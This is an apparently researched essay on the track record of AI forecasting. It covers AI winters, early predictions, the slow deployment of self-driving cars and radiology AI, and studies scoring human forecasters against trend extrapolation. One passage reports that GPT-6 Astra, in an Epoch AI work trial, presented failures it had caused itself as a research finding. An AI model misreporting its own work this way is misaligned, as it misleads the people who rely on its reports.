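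AI ability kept improving through the second AI winter, though the work often went by other names. Neural network researchers called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, so the fall in mentions of AI overstates the decline in the work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), the field advanced from 1997 to 2000 on growing computing power, without major funding. None of these sources measures AI ability continuously over the period, so we can't tell from them how much faster it would have grown with more money.

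### What the early optimists extrapolated

A common argument holds that AI forecasters have always been too optimistic, so today's forecasters probably are too. Muehlhauser tested this by reading the early forecasts in context. Three researchers made most of the famous ones:

- **Herbert Simon** said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser notes that Simon still expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.
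- **I. J. Good**, a mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, so in eight years the goal had receded by sixteen.
- **Marvin Minsky** wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine's 1970 report that he expected human-level intelligence in three to eight years is doubtful, because Minsky denied saying it and the article contained many errors.

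These forecasts were mostly guesses based on a few demonstrations. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and some of his contemporaries thought that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles of all intelligence. Good reasoned that once engineers could match the intelligence of a small lizard, they would need only more money to match that of a human baby.

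Minsky came closest to extrapolating in 1961, when he said that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems ten times as difficult as those it had solved about two years before. That is a very short record, and difficulty had no agreed unit. The 704 was 2.9 million times slower than a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone, but Minsky thought it possible that, with more memory, it could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas.

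Forecasts that extrapolated a measured trend came later and were rare. Muehlhauser knew of only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. These forecasts had little to do with the expert systems boom, because its backers were promising useful narrow programs.

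The early optimists also failed to persuade many of their colleagues. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, heard Minsky's bets on the same occasion and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

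So the failure of these forecasts is weak evidence against trend extrapolation, but better evidence against assuming that steady progress will follow an impressive demonstration.

### Scoring the old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reduced each to a single date, and measured how far ahead it lay. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

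That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how a person had reached the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the same data by profession. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. The tendency to put AI about twenty years away is therefore weaker after the correction but still present, and it is strongest among the people most committed to the goal.

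The fifteen failures cannot show how often such predictions fail. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was necessarily wrong, and the dates of the rest had not yet arrived. The sample is also narrow, since Muehlhauser found that three groups supplied about 70 percent of an edited version of it: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

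Few of the forecasters had extended a measured trend, so their record doesn't directly test trend extrapolation. Armstrong and Sotala did identify the weak point in the forecasts that extended one. An argument that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed works only if AI needs no new ideas, and the forecasters often didn't show this. Moore's law, which Armstrong and Sotala called "wildly successful", had no such gap because it forecast only the number of components on a chip.

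### A base rate from two events

The simplest forecast based on AI winters divides their number by the years that have passed. Two winters in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop gives about a 3 percent chance of one beginning each year. The table shows how much that estimate depends on what counts as a winter and which years one could have begun in.

| What the forecaster counts | Winters | Years | Rate per year | Chance within five years |
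|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both winters since 1956 | 2 | 70 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Only the late-1980s collapse, following Haigh | 1 | 70 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Both winters, leaving out the years already in one | 2 | 44 | 4.5% | 21% |
| Both winters, plus the cuts to machine translation (1966) and neural networks (about 1969) | 4 | 70 | 5.7% | 25% |
| Only the period since 2012, when deep learning took off | 0 | 14 | 0% | 0% |

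The third row excludes the winter years, assumed to be 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2007, because a new winter cannot begin during one. Haigh describes the second winter as a two-decade slump, but Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, which would lower the rate to about 3.6 percent.

Even with an agreed definition, two winters are too few to estimate their frequency precisely. If winters begin at random at a constant rate, two in 70 years gives a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate of about 0.3 to 10 percent a year. The chance of a winter beginning in the next ten years could then be anywhere from 3 to 64 percent.

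The two AI winters may not be independent either. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the AI researcher James Hendler, in which American funding cuts in the 1970s helped cause the winter of the 1980s. If so, the record contains closer to one independent event than two.

Counting AI winters may also be the wrong approach. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) reviews 16 published timelines of AI's summers and winters and concludes that the history is many overlapping hype cycles, not a single wave. None of the timelines shows the Semantic Web, a large effort to make web pages readable by machines, as a boom, and they usually label those years a winter. A forecaster who counted such cycles separately would have a longer list of busts, but most would be too small to reverse the whole field.

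The 3 percent applies to funding and interest. It gives no rate for a reversal in ability, since neither winter included one.

### Forecasts of a third winter

The best-known forecast of a third winter is *AI winter is well on its way*, a blog post by the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018). He wrote that a winter was almost certain to come at some point, "perhaps sooner rather than later". The forecast has not come true in the eight and a half years since, though it can never strictly be proven wrong because he gave no date.

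His evidence was mixed. He was right that self-driving cars were behind schedule. Nvidia's test car could not drive ten miles without a human taking over, and Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* listed promises of autonomous cars from Tesla for 2018, General Motors for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three missed their dates. He also counted tweets by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which fell from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018, but this is weak evidence about the technology.

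His main technical argument was that deep learning did not scale. Image classifiers with about ten times the compute of AlexNet had already reached nearly the best possible results on ImageNet, the standard test, so more compute added little. He mistook this saturation of the benchmark for a limit on what more compute could achieve. He did notice that machine translation was using all the compute it could get. Scaling turned out to work well for language, and OpenAI released GPT-3 two years later.

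Mind Matters (2019) reported that researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had "admitted that the end is near". It quoted the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who said, fairly for the time, that a system trained to superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other. But GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks without separate training for each, appeared five months later. *AI Winter Sets In*, a newsletter item apparently from the same year, gave the better forecast, finding little sign of winter even though DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million.

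In October 2025, Goldman (2025) gave a milder warning in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, describing a "cold snap" for companies working with AI. Spending on computing still kept rising in 2026.

These forecasters were wrong about timing, but the lack of a winter since 2018 is weak evidence that none will come. If the chance of a winter were 3 percent a year, there would still have been a 78 percent chance of none in those years. Their more instructive mistake was treating disappointing products as a sign that funding was about to fall. Between 2018 and 2025, the compute in the largest training runs doubled more than eleven times.

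### How investment could reverse now

The case for a reversal today is financial and does not require AI to stop improving. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion that went into expert systems in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. Research is also concentrated on large language models. The number of papers accepted by the AAAI conference with that term or its abbreviation in the title rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Senator also cites a finding from MIT that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

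Spending has risen greatly since then, and much of the leading laboratories' money comes from a few suppliers and lenders. Haigh thinks early AI was vulnerable because it relied on a handful of sponsors. Today's sponsors are far richer, but they are financially linked. Broadcom, for example, has partly guaranteed the debt for Anthropic's chips. If one large borrower defaulted, a supplier would lose money along with the lenders, and other borrowers might find it harder to get loans.

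The Lisp machine shows how progress itself could cause a reversal. The price of matching a given AI model falls quickly, so a developer must keep selling new abilities or much larger volumes to repay its debts. If cheaper models became good enough for most customers, the leading developers could lose revenue while AI as a whole kept improving, as the Lisp machine maker Symbolics lost revenue when ordinary workstations caught up.

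Conditions in 2026 do not yet look like those of 1987, when Symbolics was losing customers. Demand for AI has been outgrowing the supply of computing capacity, and Senator points out that some of the world's best-capitalised companies now make the specialised hardware. He sees three ways the boom could end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a slow deflation to realistic uses; or AI meeting or exceeding expectations, as the internet eventually did. The shortage makes an immediate collapse unlikely, but it does not reliably predict demand several years ahead, when the data centres that companies are now ordering will be running.

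Benchmark scores would give little warning of a reversal. The Vietnam-era law on military research, the end of "Star Wars" and Reagan's budget cuts were all outside events that hurt AI. A rise in interest rates or a fall in the stock market could do the same now.

AI capabilities would probably keep improving after a fall in funding, but more slowly than they do now. In the 1990s, AI researchers benefited from faster chips that other industries paid for. Today, most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, so if budgets were flat, training compute would grow only as chips improved. If budgets halved and then stayed flat, better chips would take about 21 months to bring training compute back to its previous level.

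Even after a fall in investment, developers would still own the chips they had already bought, and their training methods would keep getting more efficient. If chips and methods both improved at recent rates, the effective compute that a fixed budget buys would grow about 3.7-fold a year. This is an upper estimate, because researchers need compute to find better methods, and a bust might slow the development of new chips. An expected fall in investment is therefore a reason to forecast slower progress in AI ability, but forecasting a plateau requires a separate argument.

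## Forecasts of real-world use

AI systems can improve for years before many people rely on them for a particular job. Forecasts of deployment, meaning use in ordinary work and life, therefore have a different record from forecasts of computing power or test scores, and forecasters who expected delay have usually been more accurate. Trend extrapolation is also hard to apply at first, because a service nobody offers yet has no growth rate to extend.

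### Promises about self-driving cars

Companies made many dated promises of self-driving cars in the second half of the 2010s. The table compares five of them with what followed.

| Company | Promise | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Self-driving cars | 2018 | In mid-2026, a taxi service with staff in the cars or following behind |
| General Motors | Self-driving cars | 2019 | Its Cruise taxis ran in San Francisco until 2023, and GM closed Cruise in 2024 |
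| Ford | Self-driving cars | 2021 | Its partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
| Lyft | Most rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Most rides still have human drivers |
| Waymo | Enough cars for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 71,000 trips a day in November 2026 |

The promise from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is the easiest to score. In 2018, Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced plans to build up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, which is still 3.8 doublings short of that daily figure more than four years after the due date.

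The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Of the 18 due by the end of 2025, none came true on time, and by his count none has come true since. His standard is strict, because he does not count a car as self-driving if a remote worker can tell it what to do. Under a looser standard, some of the forecasts would count as having come true late.

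Promises from companies that already ran a driverless service have a better record. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It then promised five more cities for 2026, which would have made ten. By November it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Tesla, which still had a safety monitor in each taxi, promised in October 2025 to have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later it promised only to double its fleet of 30. It also promised to open in six more cities by the end of the year and opened in none.

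Even Waymo has reversed parts of its expansion. It began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, stopped them nationwide in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them but continues to offer rides on city streets.

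The ban did not follow from a poor average safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles, over which its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse. The November incidents caused no collisions. A forecaster who extrapolated Waymo's crash statistics would have had no warning of the ban.

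### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He has consistently been more sceptical than the industry, and his scorecard is the longest-running public record of a forecaster who expects delay. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well, but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

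In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates, leaving 19 open. The table gives a selection.

| Event | Brooks's date | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Hit |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 13 Waymo operating areas in November 2026 | Probable hit |
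| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Hit by his own count |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | About eight years too cautious |
| Conversational agents with long-term context in wide use | 2025 | Not achieved, in his judgement | Too optimistic |
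| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights | Too optimistic |

The San Francisco taxis are his biggest miss on AI. He qualifies it by arguing that Waymo delivered less than the industry had promised. Remote staff can give a car instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He says companies do not publish how often their cars need remote help, though people believe it is every few miles. This is a fair point about cost, but passengers can still hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel, which he had not expected before 2032.

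Counting large language models as a successful prediction is also generous, because they are deep neural networks and it is odd to treat them as something beyond deep learning. Brooks correctly expected the next big thing to come from papers already in print, but he admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

His "not before" predictions are also easy to get right. Each one counts as correct if the event never happens, and only one of his 18 predictions about cars and transport also gives a latest date. A forecaster who had written "not before 2100" for every event would have a good score so far without giving any useful information. The predictions are more informative when the date is close to the event, as it may be in the one about 50 cities. Waymo grew from five cities to 13 operating areas in under 11 months. At that pace it would reach 50 around February 2028, only weeks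 after Brooks's earliest date. One area can also include several large cities, so he may have closed the question too soon.

Brooks also missed how fast deployment can grow once a technology works. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, so total launches grew 38 percent a year. He had made no forecast for the Falcon 9 and says he did not foresee so many launches. His general pessimism about AI has been less accurate than his predictions with specific dates. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Spending on AI has since risen steeply.

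### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

The number of radiologists rose instead. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. That September, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

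Hinton's forecast combined two claims that should be scored separately. The first was that software would read scans better than doctors, and software has become good at reading many specific kinds of scan. The second, unstated, was that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and colleagues, overseeing scans and teaching. If software did all the interpreting, a hospital with a fixed workload could manage with about a third fewer radiologists. If cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order more of them, the hospital might need just as many. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would by now have gone ten years without new trainees.

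### Tests and finished work

Computer work faces fewer physical obstacles than driving, but there too, real-world use lags behind test results. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, while AI's economic effects remained muted.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards they set for employees, where 100 percent would mean that a person could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65 percent. Staff would have rejected or revised every output.

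A model can score 65 percent mostly by meeting the easier requirements, so the score does not mean it is two thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit too low, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which would have left a manager who trusted the report worse off than one who had no report.

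Six newer models took the same kind of trial in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none reached the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a top score on an index that combines benchmarks does not mean that a model can do such work unaided. These are small trials at one research organisation, and its work is more open-ended than most office work.

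Programming offers much larger samples. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by saved changes, rose 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, 140 percent once developers added interactive agents, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. The gains shrank at each later stage between writing code and people using it. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 percent rise in activity came with 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores increased moderately, but total app use did not.

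Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can barely make up for a shortage of the other. The standard formula with that elasticity, if both kinds of effort have equal weight, is

*output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Here *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, a 180 percent increase, lifts output by only 24 percent. An unlimited increase in *A* would lift it by 26 percent. Even then, people would have to do their own part of the work, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, about 59 percent faster to double output. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the result is close to the measured 30 percent rise in releases. It also implies that better coding models alone would now add very little.

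An earlier study supports the same conclusion. It found that the AI-assisted share of new American code rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in early 2025, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that programmers' productivity had risen by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that all of the gain went to experienced programmers. The data end before autonomous agents became common.

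### Why deployment takes longer

Where mistakes are dangerous, rare failures are the main obstacle to using AI. Claude Opus 4.6 has a METR time horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent success, but extending the same fitted curve to 99 percent gives less than half a minute. If the whole curve keeps shifting towards longer tasks at a constant rate, 99 percent reliability on a 12-hour task arrives about 11 doublings after 50 percent reliability does. That is 2.7 years at the recent doubling time of 89 days and 6.4 years at the older one of seven months. These figures are only a rough guide, because the curve is unreliable that far from the data. But they show how someone can extrapolate the 50 percent trend correctly and still expect useful products much too soon, if customers need 99 percent reliability.

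Rare failures also take a long time to measure. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

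Some failures affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and many of them sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Brooks describes intersections blocked by waiting cars. Remote help that is easy to provide on an ordinary day ran short when the cars needed it most, and testing one car at a time could not have revealed this problem.

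Regulators respond to particular failures, and their decisions come in discrete steps. California allowed freeway driving, restricted it in May and banned it in November, while the cars' average crash record stayed good. Waymo chose to pause everywhere in response, so rides also stopped in Arizona, Texas and Florida.

Liability makes companies more cautious than their average results would justify. Each human driver's insurer pays for that driver's crashes, but a company that runs a fleet of driverless cars is liable for all of the fleet's crashes. A Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about it. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. In radiology, Mousa found malpractice insurers that cover only readings a licensed physician has reviewed. Hospitals with such policies must keep paying doctors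 to review scans, however accurate the software becomes.

Organisations then have to rearrange work around the new tool. A model that meets 65 percent of a standard saves time only if a person can find and fix its mistakes faster than they could do the job from scratch. The release figures suggest that many software teams now write code faster but have not changed the later stages of their work.

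Most of these obstacles justify a later forecast because they come one after another. A product has to work, then be shown to work, then get permission and insurance, and only then can firms reorganise around it. A forecaster who times only the first step will be too early even if every step goes smoothly. More computing power does little to shorten the later steps, a central argument of the "AI as Normal Technology" position. None of these obstacles implies that AI's abilities will plateau.

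### Steep growth after a late start

Someone who trusts trends can reply that delays affect when deployment starts, and that growth afterwards can be very fast. Waymo had driverless taxis in three US cities at the start of 2025 and 13 operating areas less than two years later. In April 2025 Alphabet reported more than 250,000 paid Waymo rides a week, five times as many as a year before. A forecast of no change, based on the missed promises of 2018 to 2022, would have been badly wrong about that year.

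Extrapolation was less accurate over the next 19 months. The table scores three forecasting rules that start from the April 2025 figure, taking the November 2026 total as 500,000 rides a week.

| Rule, starting from 250,000 rides a week | Forecast for November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth a year | 3.1 million | −2.6 |
| Half as many doublings a year | 880,000 | −0.8 |
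| No change | 250,000 | +1.0 |

Waymo says only that it gives more than half a million rides, so the true errors may differ slightly. Ridership doubled, but extrapolating the one-year trend was less accurate than assuming no growth. Cars, depots, remote staff and permits all have to grow with demand, and a young service grows fastest while it is small.

Software has fewer such limits, which makes the reply stronger for office work. In Epoch AI's trial, a task stays with a person whether a model does 40 percent or 90 percent of it well enough, so models can improve steadily for a long time without visibly changing jobs. Once a model meets the standard, a firm can hand the task over almost at once. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that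 step. If many tasks have similar standards, models could meet a large number of them within a short period.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring real-world use. Human graders compare AI results with a professional's on 240 real freelance projects, together worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the share of projects on which the best AI at least matched the professional rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months. Another 6.4-fold rise would take the share past 100 percent, so a forecaster has to extend the log-odds instead. These rose by about 2.0, and the same gain over the next eight months would bring the share to 59 percent, compared with 16 percent under a no-change forecast.

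Some of the rise may come from better testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that testers now run each model with the strongest available software for its family. This is closer to how businesses use the models, but it means the two scores do not measure the models alone. The projects are also self-contained jobs with a clear brief, and no client has to trust the AI with another job afterward.

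## Human forecasters against simple rules

Most people who forecast AI look at the trend, think about what might speed it up or slow it down, and settle on a number without applying a formula. Several studies have collected such forecasts and later scored them, and two also applied mechanical rules to the same questions. Forecasters have mostly underestimated measured AI ability since 2022.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

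From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

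| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

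Both groups gave each of these outcomes a probability below 50%, and the superforecasters' probabilities were well under half the experts'. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant.

The Institute also scored two rules on the same questions, a no-change forecast and an extrapolation of the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

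The rules did well, but this is only indirect evidence about AI. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those. The Institute's summary pools the rules' scores over all 38 questions. The no-change forecast must have failed on the Olympiad at least, since no AI system could perform at that level in 2022. Its good overall score therefore came from other subjects.

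The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which is 5.0 and 5.9 doublings too high. So participants were not cautious about technology in general, and adjusting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

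The tournament's forecasters were very cautious about spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, converts their answers into inputs for a model of AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and experts by 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year, so even a 20 percent forecast falls behind by a factor of two each year. Spending has so far grown much faster than either group expected, but the tournament also asked about distant dates, and spending could still slow enough to bring the long-run average down.

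### Where people beat a projection

In an earlier test on its forecasting site Foretell, CSET found that a crowd's forecasts were more accurate than trend projections. The test covered 16 quantities relevant to technology policy, such as trade with China, visas and military spending on AI. For each one, CSET asked the crowd for a forecast and projected past data forward with a form of exponential smoothing that continues the recent trend without damping it. It divided each error by the width of the projection's 95 percent interval to make errors on steady and erratic quantities comparable.

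For example, the projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval of $151 billion, and the crowd forecast $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd missed by $50 billion, or 0.3 times the interval, and the projection missed by $75 billion, or 0.5 times the interval.

Over all 16 quantities, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56. The crowd was closer on eight, the projection was closer on three, and five were ties, with errors within 0.1 of each other. If both were equally good, the crowd would be closer on at least eight of the eleven quantities that weren't ties about 11 percent of the time by chance, so the result suggests that the crowd was better but doesn't establish it.

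The pandemic helps to explain the human forecasters' advantage. In 2020 people could read about it, while a projection from past data did not account for it. One of the two largest departures from trend was in the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, which a person could easily have predicted. The advantage may be much smaller in a year without such an obvious shock.

The crowd's judgement on AI was poor. It expected the US Defense Department's AI contracts and grants to rise well above the trend, but they fell below it. It expected investment in facial recognition companies, and media controversy about the technology, to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. CSET adds that some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting, which would have made the crowd look more accurate than it was.

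Other studies compare forecasters with uninformed guessing. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting website, analysed its 152 AI questions that had answers by then. It graded yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On 64 such questions, the median user forecast scored 0.207 and Metaculus's own weighted version scored 0.182. The other 88 questions asked for a number. On those, the median user forecast had an error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range.

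So Metaculus users knew something about AI. But anybody can answer 50 percent without looking at the data, and Metaculus did not compare its users with a trend line, which is much harder to beat.

### Forecasts for 2025

The record for the end of 2025 is more detailed. AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. The group expected much faster AI progress than the 2022 participants or the general public did.

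Five of the questions were about benchmarks, and the table covers the four with percentage scores. The last two columns give the errors, in log-odds, of the median forecast and of a forecast of no change from the old score. A plus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
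| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 | +0.8 |

The median forecast clearly beat the no-change forecast on three benchmarks and roughly tied with it on SWE-bench Verified. The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine-learning research on a scale where 1 is a human expert's result. Forecasters expected 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. That outcome comes from one model's results on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

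Epoch AI originally described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, because the highest known score was then 66.3 percent. The later correction to 72.6 percent doubled the forecast's error.

Forecasters' written reasons help explain two of the misses. On Cybench, several people reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish a high score because it would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores had reached the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the ceiling, which they put at around 90 percent. The score stopped at 81 percent, although models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems.

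The most striking error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey's $4.7 billion baseline relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $6.4 billion by that December. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two- to threefold a year, so the table applies those rates to Epoch AI's estimate.

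| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Revenue | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change from $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion | +2.2 |
| Twofold growth | $12.8 billion | +1.2 |
| Median forecast | $16 billion | +0.9 |
| Threefold growth | $19.2 billion | +0.7 |

Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who extrapolated at the top of the usual range would have forecast well below that, and their forecasts would still have been too low with any reasonable starting figure.

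The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent, up from roughly 0.4 percent a year earlier, so the forecast was 1.7 doublings too high, while a no-change forecast would have been only about half a doubling too low. Some respondents had expected job losses to push the figure up sharply.

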